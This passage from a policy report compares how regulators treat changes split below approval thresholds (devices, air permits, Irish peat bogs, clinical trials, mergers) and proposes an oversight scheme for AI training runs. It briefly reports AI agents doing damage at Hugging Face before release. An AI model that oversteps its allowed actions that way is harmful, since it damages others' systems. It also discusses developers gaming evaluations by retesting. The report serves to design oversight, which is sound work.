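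A partial remedy is to borrow FDA's ordinary rule that unexpected test results reopen a decision. A developer could write down what it expects a change to do, run a broad set of tests on the new and approved versions, and treat any large unpredicted difference as outside the plan. This would catch surprises only in what the tests cover, but the developer would not have to set a pass mark for every ability in advance.

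Intended use is also a weaker boundary for a general-purpose model. In FDA's example, the monitor's maker needed a new submission for an ability it wanted to advertise. If a chatbot becomes able to design a computer virus, users can try to exploit that ability whether or not the developer mentions it. A change plan for such a model would have to limit what the model can do, including abilities the developer doesn't intend to sell.

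A device maker can finish testing a retrained model before any hospital installs it, but a frontier model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A plan for a training run would therefore need tests at intermediate checkpoints and conditions for stopping. It would also need an expiry date, probably within months, because AI tests go out of date quickly.

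## Pollution permits and environmental assessment: when several projects count as one

The FDA rarely has to decide which design changes belong together, because device makers compare whole devices. Under US air pollution law, a company compares each project with the limit separately, so it can try to avoid a permit by describing one large project as several small ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has changed its position more than once on when to count several projects as one.

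### New Source Review

The US permit programme, New Source Review, applies before a company builds or modifies a large industrial plant. An existing plant needs a major permit for a project that raises its emissions of a pollutant by at least a set amount. For nitrogen oxides the amount appears to be 40 tons a year, which readers can check in 40 CFR 52.21. A major permit is expensive to comply with, because the plant must use the best available pollution controls or, where the air already fails national standards, achieve the lowest emission rate it can. A smaller project may need only a minor permit, usually from the state, or none.

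EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018) describes the two steps of the calculation. The company first works out the increase in emissions from the project alone. If that reaches the limit, the company adds the other increases and decreases at the plant over a five-year period. The project needs a major permit only if both results reach the limit. A company therefore never has to calculate the five-year total if each project stays below the limit on its own.

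Suppose a car factory plans three projects that would each add 30 tons of nitrogen oxides a year: a larger paint line with gas heaters, a larger gas oven to cure the extra paint, and a new boiler for another building.

| How the regulator groups the projects | Increase to compare with 40 tons | Major permit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All separate | 30, 30 and 30 | None |
| Paint line with oven, boiler separate | 60 and 30 | For the paint line and oven |
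| All together | 90 | For all three |

The second step can still remove the need for a permit. If the factory had cut 60 tons by shutting down an old furnace within the five years, the net increase from all three projects would be 30 tons.

A cumulative rule would require a permit at the second project, when the total reaches 60 tons. In the early 1980s, an EPA regional office asked whether plants had to add up small changes in this way. Meyers noted in *Net Emission Increase under PSD* that EPA's explanation of the rules had implied that they did. By 1993, however, EPA held that it could not require this for every small increase, so it needed an aggregation test instead.

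### Twelve permits at a 3M research centre

The best-known dispute concerned a 3M research centre in Maplewood, Minnesota, which received 12 minor permits in 18 months. Four of them, from October 1991 to March 1992, together allowed an extra 119.2 tons a year of volatile organic compounds, which help to form smog. That is an average of about 30 tons per permit, below the 40-ton limit for these compounds that EPA had discussed in an earlier letter to 3M. For nitrogen dioxide, even the total for the four permits was just under 40 tons, at 39.4.

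3M said that independent divisions had funded the projects and that each was viable without the others, and Minnesota's pollution agency accepted this. In June 1993 Rasnic conceded in *Applicability of New Source Review Circumvention Guidance to 3M* that the company's records arguably supported its account, but he still thought the permits might have been wrong. The law treated the centre as one facility, and he thought 3M should not benefit from "the absence of a plant-wide production plan".

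Rasnic listed five kinds of evidence that a company was avoiding a major permit:

- several applications for minor permits within a short time
- applications for loans or bonds that treat the projects as one, or projects that would not pay without each other
- forecasts of demand or production above what the permits allow
- statements by the company about how it plans to run the plant
- EPA's own analysis of whether a sensible management would have planned the projects together.

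He did not think EPA had to prove intent. Changes that 3M had planned separately in good faith might still need a major permit if together they fitted the plant's production goals for a short planning period. In a phrase that later caused most of the trouble, he reasoned that 3M's projects could not be presumed independent because they all served the plant's "overall basic purpose" of supporting research.

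Rasnic also suggested that EPA could avoid having to decide which projects were related by setting one emissions cap for the whole plant, which 3M could raise only through a major permit. The agency had recently helped to develop such a cap for another 3M site, in St. Paul. Under a cap, the company can make as many small changes as it likes within the total. A limit on the total compute in an approved AI model would work the same way.

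### The "substantially related" test

In 2006, EPA proposed to count projects as one if they depended on each other to be technically or economically viable. Many commenters objected that the definitions were too rigid. One thought it virtually impossible to write a usable test of economic dependence, because the processes at most plants are somewhat interrelated. EPA dropped the proposed text and, in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2009), adopted a looser test that counts changes as one project if they are "substantially related".

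Two changes can meet this test if they have an apparent technical or economic connection, or if one could operate alone but would lose much of its benefit without the other. Evidence of such a relationship includes joint planning, such as a shared engineering study or capital budget, as well as closeness in time and a functional connection between the equipment. None of these is decisive, and EPA gave examples to show how it would weigh them.

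| Changes | One project? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New burners on a boiler, and changes to its air supply | Yes | The burners would work badly without the new air supply |
| A heater for making a new product, and a tank to hold the product | Yes | The factory needs the tank once it makes the product |
| A larger paint line, and a larger oven | Yes | The oven handles the extra output |
| A larger paint line, and a boiler upgrade to drive a steam pump elsewhere | Probably not | The paint line has no need of the higher-pressure steam |
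| Changes to two production lines with no shared equipment | Usually not | Nothing connects them |

Two changes do not count as one project just because they happen close together. Refineries and power stations, for example, do many unrelated jobs during the same planned shutdown because it is cheaper to do them while the plant is idle. But if changes are three or more years apart, regulators may presume that they are not substantially related. The period runs from one approval to the next or, for changes without a permit, from the start of construction. Evidence that the changes are related can overturn the presumption, and EPA gives the example of a company plan for linked improvements in 2009 and 2013. For changes less than three years apart, there is no presumption either way.

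EPA chose three years because changes that far apart usually belong to different planning and funding cycles. One commenter had pointed out that power companies schedule major turbine outages every four to five years. The same reasoning would give a much shorter period for AI, because training compute grows so fast. Any fixed period also favours companies that can wait. If a factory added 39 tons every three years, each project would be presumed separate, and after nine years the factory would have added 156 tons in four projects.

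### The dispute over a narrow test

The 2009 policy took almost ten years to come into force. Two weeks after its publication, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, asked EPA to reconsider. EPA suspended the policy and in 2010 proposed to revoke it. In November 2018, EPA decided to keep it, citing the public comments and the new administration's priorities. EPA's web page *Project Aggregation* lists the 2018 decision first in its guidance, though there may have been later changes. State and local agencies, which issue the vast majority of major permits, may keep their own interpretation.

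The main argument for a narrow test is that the 1993 memorandum could be read to cover almost everything. Any two investments at a plant support its basic purpose, if only because both are meant to make a profit. EPA also wanted companies to know before construction whether they needed a permit. Until 2009, companies had to work this out from EPA's letters about other plants, and EPA wrote many of those letters after the work at those plants was done.

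In 2006, a court ruled in *New York v. EPA* that the law covers any change within the ordinary meaning of "physical change". Citing this ruling, NRDC argued that a group of changes might fit that meaning without being substantially related, so the test left out changes that Congress had meant to include. EPA largely agreed in 2010, but by 2018 it had concluded that the ordinary meaning of one change does not include several unrelated ones, and that NRDC had given no example of a group the test would wrongly split up.

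EPA also changed its position on whether a new policy had been needed. In 2010, it found only anecdotal evidence that the old approach had caused confusion, but in 2018 it said that anecdotal evidence still counts. In 2009, it had expected the policy to change the outcome in very few cases. If that was right, the policy did little harm, but it also solved a smaller problem than its supporters claimed.

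A more serious weakness in practice is that the company creates much of the evidence. The law firm Williams Mullen, in *EPA Takes Final Action Project Aggregation Policy Under Clean Air Act*, advises companies to prepare common engineering and budget analyses for activities they want counted as one project. A company that wanted its activities counted separately could presumably commission separate analyses.

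Companies may want to combine projects because a March 2018 EPA memorandum lets them count reductions within a project at the first step. If one change adds 60 tons and another removes 25, the combined project adds 35 tons and stays under a 40-ton limit. Nuclear inspectors forbid combining changes in this way. EPA was less worried about it and thought it might encourage reductions that companies would not otherwise make.

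The narrow test also doesn't add up emissions from unrelated projects. Ninety tons of nitrogen oxides pollute the air equally whether or not the three projects that emit them are related. EPA designed the test to detect the artificial division of one project and leaves unrelated small increases to the states' minor permits.

### Peat bogs and forests in Ireland

European environmental law deals with accumulation more directly. A 1985 directive requires an environmental assessment before a government approves any project likely to have significant effects on the environment. For some types of project, including peat extraction and planting new forests, each country may set thresholds below which no assessment is needed. The European Commission took Ireland to court for setting these thresholds by area alone.

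The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999) in *Commission v Ireland*, case C-392/96, describes peat extraction in Ireland, which needed an environmental assessment only above 50 hectares. In 1994, a company began extracting peat at Clonfinane Bog in County Tipperary, a 187-hectare site that the authorities proposed to protect the following year. The company needed no assessment because it was working less than 50 hectares. By the time somebody raised the question in 1996, the works covered more than that. At least 49 companies were producing peat in Ireland, and Ireland did not dispute that no peat project had ever been assessed.

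Ireland's threshold for assessing new forests was 200 hectares at first and later 70, and applicants had to count adjacent land they had planted in the previous three years. This stopped a single applicant from splitting a forest into parts, but neighbours could each plant 70 hectares. The Pettigo Plateau, a bog of great scientific interest, covers about 2,097 hectares, so 30 separate developers could in theory have planted all of it without an assessment. Ireland replied that only a very small area there had been planted, and that the Commission had not proved any actual abuse of the thresholds.

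The Court held that the Commission did not need to prove abuse, because the defect was in the wording of the Irish law and the directive was meant to prevent damage. A country that set thresholds by size alone exceeded its discretion, because even a small project can do serious harm in a sensitive place. Countries also had to ensure that developers could not defeat the directive's purpose by splitting projects. If a country ignored cumulative effects, all projects of one type might escape assessment even though together they had significant effects.

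The ruling also covered land clearance. A survey of the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare, had found 59 newly cleared sites totalling 256 hectares. The sites averaged about 4 hectares each, and the threshold was 100. Ireland pointed out that the cleared land was less than 1% of the Burren's roughly 30,000 hectares, but the Court still found that the clearances together were likely to have significant effects. The Commission lost on sheep farming because it had not shown that putting more sheep on a hillside was a "project", and a cumulative rule counts only what the law treats as a project.

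The judgment was against Ireland, not the peat companies, and it did not specify how to add projects together. Ireland lowered its thresholds in 2001, according to a summary from the FAO, the UN's food agency. Peat extraction now needs an assessment above 30 hectares, or on a smaller area if significant effects are likely.

Enforcement has been much weaker than the rule. The Irish EPA's *Large Scale Illegal Peat Extraction* (2025) reported illegal extraction at 38 sites in seven counties. The agency licenses and polices sites above 50 hectares, while local authorities are responsible for smaller ones. According to RTÉ's *Illegal peat extraction causing catastrophic damage*, many operators have shrunk their sites to below 50 hectares to avoid the agency's oversight. Their work is still illegal, but the agency considers the local authorities' enforcement "patently inadequate". The European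 Commission referred Ireland to the Court again in its *June infringements package* (2026), mainly over sites below 50 hectares. An AI regulator that left small changes to a weaker supervisor would give developers the same reason to keep their changes small, even if the rules were identical for large and small changes.

### Two companies on one bog

The 50-hectare licensing limit has its own aggregation test, which adds together peat extraction "in the same installation by the same person". In *Environmental Protection Agency -v- Harte Peat Ltd & anor* (Barrett, 2014), the Irish High Court considered two companies with the same shareholders. One leased about 44 hectares from the other, which also owned the adjacent land across a public road. Together the two areas exceeded 50 hectares.

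The companies argued that the law did not add their land together because they were separate legal persons. The agency wanted to count all land within the same bog where there was a technical connection, such as water flowing between the sites, as well as access roads, storage areas and settling ponds. Its lawyer accepted that a connection through water needed some rational limit, since water can link places that are far apart.

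A developer could similarly put two training runs in two subsidiaries. A test based on who carries out a change is easy to apply, but developers could easily avoid it if forming another company is cheap. The test would need to treat companies under common control as one.

### Five tests compared

| Test | What the regulator has to prove | Difficulty of proof | Main error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
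| Common purpose | The changes serve the same goal | Easy for a broad goal, hard for a specific plan | A broad goal joins nearly everything |
| Technical dependence | One change works badly, or is worth much less, without the other | Moderate, because engineers can inspect the equipment | Misses independent changes that add up |
| Timing | The changes happened close together | Easy | Joins unrelated work and misses patient splitting |
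| Funding | The changes shared a budget, loan or approval | Hard without the company's records | Misses changes with separate budgets |
| Combined effect | The changes together have a significant effect | Hard without a common measure, but no link is needed | Can hold one company responsible for changes by others |

The tests give different results for the nuclear section's example, in which a developer lengthens a training run in May to improve coding, then adds biology data in June for a customer. These count as two changes under a test of technical dependence, and also under a test of funding if the customer pays for the data. Under a test of timing, they count as one. Under a test of common purpose, they count as one if the purpose is taken to be a better model, and as two if the first is meant to improve coding and the second biology. Under a test of combined effect, they count as one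 if the resulting model is significantly better at dangerous biology than the approved version.

Combined effect is the most useful of the five for changes to a single model, because the regulator can test the whole changed model, much as device makers test a whole device. The combined effect is also easier to prove than it was in Ireland, where the effects were spread over many bogs and owners.

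The other tests are needed when the changes end up in different models. If two subsidiaries each train a model just below a limit, no single model shows the combined effect. The regulator would then have to look for shared data, code or staff, or a plan to merge the results. Timing could help it choose which pairs of runs to examine, as EPA recommends for factories, but it would have to decide whether to count them as one based on how they are connected.

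## Clinical trials: amendments to an approved protocol

A clinical trial protocol is the closest match to an AI evaluation protocol among the older documents that regulators approve, because both are written plans for a test. The trial protocol sets out who may take part, what treatment they receive, what the researchers will measure and how they will analyse the results. Changing it can harm participants. It can also ruin the evidence, especially if the researchers choose the change after seeing the data.

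### Who decides that a change is substantial

The main EU law is *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Clinical Trials Regulation. A change is a substantial modification if it is "likely to have a substantial impact" on the safety or rights of participants or on the reliability of the data. The sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) classifies each change. The European Commission explains the categories in its questions and answers on the regulation.

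| Effect of the change | What the sponsor must do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes it a new trial | Apply for a new authorisation | A different main objective |
| Substantial | Get approval first | Excluding patients at risk of liver damage |
| Not substantial, but relevant to supervision | Update the EU database | New contact details |
| Neither | Keep a record and include the change in the next substantial application | A corrected typing error |

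Under the Commission's cumulative rule, several changes relevant to supervision can add up to a substantial modification, and several substantial modifications can add up to a new trial. The rule sets no number of changes or time period for either, so sponsors also have to judge the combined effect of their changes. They list the smallest changes in their next application for a substantial modification instead of reporting each one as they make it. An AI regulator could ask for a similar list, which would give it a record of small changes without a separate report for each.

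Sponsors can also plan changes in advance. In an adaptive trial, the protocol describes how early results will alter the later stages, for example by dropping a dose that works badly. The sponsor can usually make those changes without a new approval.

The United Kingdom has had new rules since 28 April 2026, set out in the government guidance *Clinical trials for medicines*. The sponsor again classifies each change, but the medicines regulator now automatically approves some substantial modifications within 14 days. An ethics committee may still need to review them, which can take 35 days. An application with several changes gets automatic approval only if all of them qualify. Sponsors therefore have a reason to submit the qualifying changes separately, which seems harmless as long as the regulator still reviews the others in full.

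Michigan State University tells its researchers that the institutional review board (the US term for an ethics committee) must approve all changes to approved research in advance, "no matter how minor". Splitting a change into smaller ones therefore doesn't avoid review. The size of a change still affects who reviews it. The University of Virginia's *Modification of an Approved Protocol* (2019) allows expedited review of one-off exceptions to a protocol if they are minor and don't increase risk, while larger ones go to a meeting of the board. A researcher could split a large change to get the expedited review, though someone would still review every part.

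UCSF's *Protocol Amendments* gives examples of changes that meet the FDA's threshold for drug trials. They include "any increase" in a participant's dose beyond the protocol, but only a "significant increase" in the number of participants. Splitting a dose increase doesn't avoid the threshold, because even the smallest step meets it, but adding participants a few at a time might avoid it.

The FDA does not formally approve protocol amendments, according to Penn State's *Reporting Under IND (Protocol Amendments)*. The sponsor may make a change once it has submitted the change to the FDA and the institutional review board has approved it. The 2001 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations allows these two steps in either order.

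### Urgent safety changes

Both systems let researchers act to protect participants before seeking approval. In the EU, if an unexpected event is likely to seriously affect the balance of benefit and risk, the sponsor and investigator must take urgent safety measures and then notify the countries concerned, apparently within seven days.

The US exception covers only changes that eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to participants. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects* expects such changes to be rare. The university's researchers must report them within five business days in trials of investigational devices and within 14 in other studies, and explain why the changes could not wait. AISI's decision to restrict internet access during its hacking tests would fit an exception of this kind, but an AI developer's decision to extend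 a training run before a competitor's launch would not.

### What the threshold costs

More than three quarters of trial protocols need at least one substantial amendment, and the average is 3.3, according to industry data cited in *Navigating Protocol Amendments* (Cole and Thurmond, 2026). CenterWatch's *Protocol Amendments Continue to Increase, Report Shows* gives a similar share for 952 protocols that a Tufts University centre assessed in 2022, up from 57% in 2015. The two reports may rely on the same data. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing protocols, cites other studies with lower rates, in which 34% to 59% of trials changed their protocol after an ethics committee had approved it.

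In *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials*, Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2026) counted individual changes to the methods of 100 publicly funded UK trials. One amendment may contain several such changes. Ninety trials had changed their methods, with 846 changes in total, about 41% of which were clarifications. Of the changes with a known date, 45% came within a year of ethical approval, often when recruitment would have been starting and staff were first trying to follow the protocol.

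UK ethics committees handled 7,175 substantial amendments in 2021/22, compared with 2,674 new studies. An AI regulator that expected one application per training run could likewise spend most of its time on amendments. Implementing an amendment is also expensive for sponsors, at an average of $141,000 to $535,000 in the United States, according to 2016 estimates cited by Mott and colleagues.

*Common Clinical Trial Amendments, why they are submitted* cites earlier research suggesting that sponsors could have avoided between a third and 45% of amendments. Others followed from new safety information or the pandemic, and better planning would not have prevented them.

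Approval also takes time. EU authorities currently have up to 96 days to decide on a substantial modification, according to Jones Day's *The Proposed European Biotech Act 100 Days On* (2026), which is as long as some frontier training runs. The European Commission has proposed cutting the limit to 47 days, or 33 if the authorities ask no questions. The proposal was still being negotiated in mid-2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European Biotech Directive*.

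At present, a sponsor generally can't submit a second substantial modification while the first is under review, which encourages sponsors to combine changes. The proposal in the Council of the EU's *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act* (2026) would allow parallel applications if they concern "distinct and independent aspects" of the trial. This condition serves as an aggregation test. Without it, a change could be split between two reviewers who would each approve their half but would have rejected the whole.

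### Changes made after seeing the data

A threshold based on the size of a change doesn't account for what the researchers knew when they made the change. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. Suppose researchers test a useless drug on 12 unrelated outcomes, such as pain, sleep and blood pressure. The probability that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If one does, the researchers can make the failed trial look successful by presenting that outcome as the one they had meant to study.

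An amendment can change just one number in the protocol, such as moving the main measurement from week 12 to week 8. This does no harm if the researchers do it before the trial because the drug acts quickly, but if they do it because week 8 gave the better result, the usual 5% error rate no longer applies.

Researchers register their planned outcomes in a public, time-stamped database before a trial starts. The CONSORT reporting guideline allows them to change outcomes later, provided the published report declares and explains the change.

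### What COMPare found

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether researchers followed this guideline. For all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, they compared the report with the plan made before the trial began. They counted a change as correct if the report declared it.

| | In the original plan | Reported as planned | Missing from the report |
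| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary outcomes (the main measures) | 97 | 74 | 19 |
| Secondary outcomes | 818 | 450 | 367 |

Another five outcomes appeared in the wrong category. The reports also contained 365 new outcomes not declared as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. In all, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a correction.

These counts are consistent with Goldacre and colleagues' total of 756 discrepancies. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* attributes slightly different figures to the project, 354 outcomes missing and 357 added, perhaps from an earlier tally. The comparison between journals is weaker than the totals because the worst score for primary outcomes, 25%, comes from a journal with three trials and four primary outcomes.

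The journals published 23 of the COMPare team's 58 correction letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that researchers can't design a trial perfectly at the outset, and wrote that planning outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". That is a good argument for allowing changes, which CONSORT already does if the report declares them. Two journals said they lacked the space to report every outcome, although the reports included hundreds of new ones. The *New England Journal* also said that readers could compare the documents themselves, which took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial.

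In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 teams of trialists. One team argued that it had fixed its outcomes before unblinding, the point at which researchers learn which patients received which treatment. This argument has some merit, since it is hard to pick the outcome that favours a drug without knowing who took it. But readers can only take it into account if the report mentions the change and its date. For the same trial, COMPare found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol, so the researchers could later choose which one to use as the baseline.

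Another team complained that COMPare exaggerated the problem by counting each time point as a separate outcome. CONSORT supports COMPare's method, but the complaint is a reason not to treat 365 additions as 365 attempts to mislead. Goldacre and colleagues did not claim to know the trialists' motives or whether the misreporting changed any trial's conclusion. They were also classifying replies in a dispute they were part of. A 2015 review they cite is better evidence of bias. It included eight studies of how switching outcomes affected significance, and found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

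Disclosure in registries still looks poor. In the trials that Mott and colleagues reviewed, the registry recorded only a third of the changes to outcomes and two of the 62 changes to the analysis.

### Repeated looks at the same trial

Researchers can also get a false positive without changing any outcome, by testing the data repeatedly as they come in and stopping once the result is significant. Each test meets the 5% standard, just as each increase in the earlier compute example stayed under 10%. The table gives the standard figures for a drug with no effect, assuming equally spaced tests.

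| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false positive | Chance if each look used entirely new data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |

The middle column rises more slowly because each look includes the data from earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. It still approaches 100% as looks are added. A researcher who could keep adding patients and testing forever would eventually get a significant result from any useless drug.

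Forbidding early looks would be unethical, because a trial should stop if the drug is clearly saving or costing lives. Statisticians instead use an alpha-spending function, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983. Alpha is the total chance of a false positive that the researchers will accept, usually 5%. The function fixes how much of this budget they may have spent by the time they have collected a given fraction of the data, *t*. One common choice is

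α(t) = 4 × [1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. At the end of the trial, when *t* = 1, the formula gives exactly 5%. Here is the plan for a trial of 500 patients with five looks.

| Patients so far | Budget spent in total | Charged to this look | p-value needed to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.000001 |
| 200 | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.0008 |
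| 300 | 0.76% | 0.68% | 0.007 |
| 400 | 2.44% | 1.68% | 0.022 |
| 500 | 5.00% | 2.56% | 0.042 |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as strong as the one observed. If it is 0.03 after 400 patients, a researcher applying the 5% standard to each look would stop and announce a success, but under the plan the trial continues. The early looks make the final threshold only slightly stricter than the usual 0.05.

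Adding looks does not enlarge the budget. If the researchers also test after 350 patients, the formula allows total spending of 1.48% by then. The extra look gets about 0.7 percentage points, and the look at 400 patients gets about 1 point instead of 1.7. The rule is cumulative, so splitting gains nothing, but the researchers must choose the function before the trial and must not time a look according to the results so far.

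### What an AI evaluator could borrow

Prior registration transfers easily, since it amounts to dating and publishing the test protocol beforehand.

A total error budget is also useful for safety tests, where the error to limit is usually a false pass. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. A developer who can take the test ten times with fresh tasks and report only the best result has a 40% chance of a pass. To keep the total risk to 5%, a regulator can require each of the ten tests to have no more than a 0.5% chance of a false pass. This division works even if the tests are related in unknown ways, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

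The exact figures in the five-look plan do not apply to AI evaluations. They assume that each patient adds an independent observation of the same drug, which lets the statistician calculate how closely the result at 300 patients should resemble the result at 200. A model in training, however, changes between tests. Repeated attempts at one task also tend to succeed or fail together, and the tasks are not a random sample of all the dangerous things a model might do. Even the 0.5% in the simpler calculation would be an estimate based on doubtful assumptions.

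An error budget also does not cover a change to the protocol itself, such as a weaker harness. That change still calls for a side-by-side comparison of the old and new versions.

Someone needs to check disclosures, because all five journals in the COMPare study were listed as endorsing the CONSORT guideline, yet most of the trials they published still broke it. An AI regulator could itself compare each evaluation report with the registered protocol. This would take at most a day's work per evaluation if the regulator worked as fast as the COMPare team.

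## What the cases share, where they differ, and a scheme built from them

In all eight cases, whoever wants to make a change is also the first to judge whether it needs approval. The cases differ widely in what they measure and which version they measure it from.

| Case | Measure | Baseline | How changes count | Who classifies first | Check on compliance | Problem found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
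| AI laws in the EU and California | Compute; in the EU, also whether the change is significant | EU: unclear after the first modification. California: a fixed total | EU one-third rule: apparently each change alone. Fixed totals: cumulative | The company | EU: notification, then powers to demand information and test | None so far, but the rules are new |
| Training runs at frontier developers | Capability, safeguards and size, by judgement | Rarely stated for a run in progress | No published rule, though stage reviews cover all changes together | The developer's senior staff | Internal monitoring, and outside assessors from late 2026 | Misclassification and accumulation |
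| Evaluation protocols | Nothing fixed | The published version, if any | No binding rule | The evaluator | Published versions and data | No evasion shown, but single changes had large effects |
| Public contracts | Value | The original price | EU: cumulative for small amendments, separate for justified ones | The buyer | Public notices and purchasing records | Splitting and misclassification |
| Nuclear plants | Effect on safety | The plant as it now stands | Each change alone | The operator | Inspection of a sample, and regular reports | An incomplete evaluation; misclassification disputed |
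| Medical devices | Effect on safety or effectiveness | The last cleared version | Cumulative | The maker | Records open to inspectors | Accumulation, mostly through approved steps |
| Pollution permits and environmental assessment | Tons or hectares; in the EU, also effects | The site before the project | US: each project alone, unless related. EU: cumulative | The company | Permit authorities and courts | Accumulation, and suspected splitting |
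| Clinical trials | Effect on participants or data | The approved protocol | EU: cumulative | The sponsor | Ethics committees and public registries | Undeclared changes |

Researchers have good evidence of splitting only in public purchasing, where they had records of thousands of similar contracts. Nobody seems to have comparable records for reactors or training runs, so the lack of proven cases in those two fields is only weak evidence that operators and developers don't split changes.

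The type of measure seems to affect what goes wrong. People can aim just below a numerical limit, such as a contract value or an area of bog. A limit based on the effect on safety is harder to aim below, but people can disagree about that effect for years, as they did over San Onofre. Compute is easy to count, but a compute limit misses changes that use little compute and have large effects. An AI scheme therefore needs both kinds of limit and will have both kinds of problem.

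The device rule's baseline suits AI better than the nuclear rule's because a developer can keep the approved model for comparison, while a nuclear operator has no unmodified copy of its reactor.

### Small mergers that US authorities never saw

None of these cases gives a good measure of how much harm builds up below a threshold, because regulators know little about changes they don't review. US merger control offers better evidence. Companies planning a merger above a set size must notify the authorities and wait for a review. In 2001, the minimum deal value for notification rose from $15 million to $50 million, which exempted many deals at once.

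In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report, before and after the change. He also compared mergers between competitors with other mergers. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. In the *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"*, Wollmann (2018) estimated the rise at 324 extra mergers a year and found that the results hardly changed when he left out software companies or deals above $150 million.

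These extra mergers affected over $50 billion of US output in ten years, according to *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (American Economic Association, 2019). That is small compared with the roughly $21 trillion of revenue that the industries Wollmann studied had in a single year, so any harm would have to show up in particular local markets.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted that the higher threshold led to more mergers, but not that these mergers did harm. Wollmann had treated two companies as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, and these codes are very broad. In 52 of 80 cartel prosecutions from the 1970s, the four-digit industry was at least 100 times the size of the market the cartel affected. Companies might also have merged more often just because merging had become cheaper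 and less uncertain. Wollmann acknowledged that he could not weigh the harm against the benefits.

His next study largely answers the objection about markets. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week and rarely travel more than 20 miles for it, so clinics compete locally. A clinic is worth only about $4 million. Under a threshold of $75 million, a company could buy a rival chain of 18 clinics, worth $72 million, without reporting it, but would have to report buying a chain of 20. Medicare, the public insurance programme, sets most of the prices, so clinics compete on quality, and patients' health is a measure of harm.

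*How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann 2020) follows more than 4,300 acquisitions of individual clinics from 1996 to 2017, about half of them exempt, and calculates how much each would concentrate the local market. The usual index of concentration adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so a merger of companies with shares *a* and *b* raises it by 2*ab*. The index rises by 200 points if two of ten equal companies merge, and by about 2,200 if two of three do.

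The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the companies to sell clinics in nearly 75% of reportable acquisitions that would have raised the index by about 2,000 points. It almost never did so for exempt acquisitions, even those that left a town with a single provider. The FTC could legally challenge these too, but it rarely heard about them in time.

Wollmann's later summary of *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that after exempt acquisitions that raised the index by more than about 500 points, patients' survival rates fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86%, and hospitalisation rates rose by 4 points from 64%. He estimates that making all dialysis mergers reportable would have produced benefits of about $2.1 billion, mostly from longer lives, at a cost to the government of $10 million. The estimate depends on a model of how companies would have responded. It also leaves out the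 companies' own compliance costs, which would have to be about 200 times the government's cost to cancel the benefit.

Other evidence is less clear. *Market consolidation and mortality in patients initiating hemodialysis* examined two large acquisitions. Among 12,065 patients in areas that became much more concentrated, death was 8% more likely afterwards (confidence interval 0% to 17%). Among all 186,158 patients in the affected areas, the study found no observable effect. These results fit the idea that harm occurs only where competition largely disappears, but the 8% increase is borderline. Some health care research has found that prices did not rise more than average after mergers too small to require reporting.

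Splitting explains little of the dialysis result. Wollmann found no bunching of deals below the threshold, and only about 10% of the proposed acquisitions were partial sales of a chain. He also found about 20 sales of single clinics between large chains that would have concentrated local markets unusually strongly, which could indicate deliberate avoidance. But most of the harm seems to have come from deals that really were below the threshold. It is harder to say whether buyers often grow through a planned series of small deals, and *Serial acquisitions* describes the systematic evidence as limited.

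Across the wider economy, some companies do aim below the threshold. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), a summary of research by Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, reports an unusual number of US deals just under it between 2001 and 2019. The cluster moved each year with the threshold and did not appear in hotels and real estate, which are always exempt. Buyers in these deals more often used earnouts (later payments that depend on the acquired company's results) and kept the acquired company's chief executive. Such terms can make a lower official price acceptable to the seller. This resembles lowering a contract estimate more than splitting a purchase.

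The dialysis study is a strong argument for making AI developers report even the changes they are free to make. A regulator can make little use of a legal power to examine small changes if it doesn't know about them. But the FTC could tell from market shares which deals to worry about, while an AI regulator has no equally reliable measure of which changes are dangerous.

### A specimen scheme

The following scheme covers one training run and the protocol for testing the resulting model. The numbers are illustrative.

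| Part | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Ledger | The developer records every change since the last approval, however small, in storage that nobody can overwrite. The regulator can read it at any time |
| Compute limit | A new approval is necessary once additions since the last one exceed 10% of the approved compute. Fine-tuning and synthetic data count, and reductions do not offset additions |
| Changes that need approval at any size | Removing or weakening monitoring, giving the model new tools or network access, adding a new kind of reward signal, or altering the scorer, harness or pass mark |
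| Aggregation test | All changes to one model count together, and the developer regularly tests the changed model against the approved one. Changes to different models count together if companies under common control share weights or data, or plan to merge the results |
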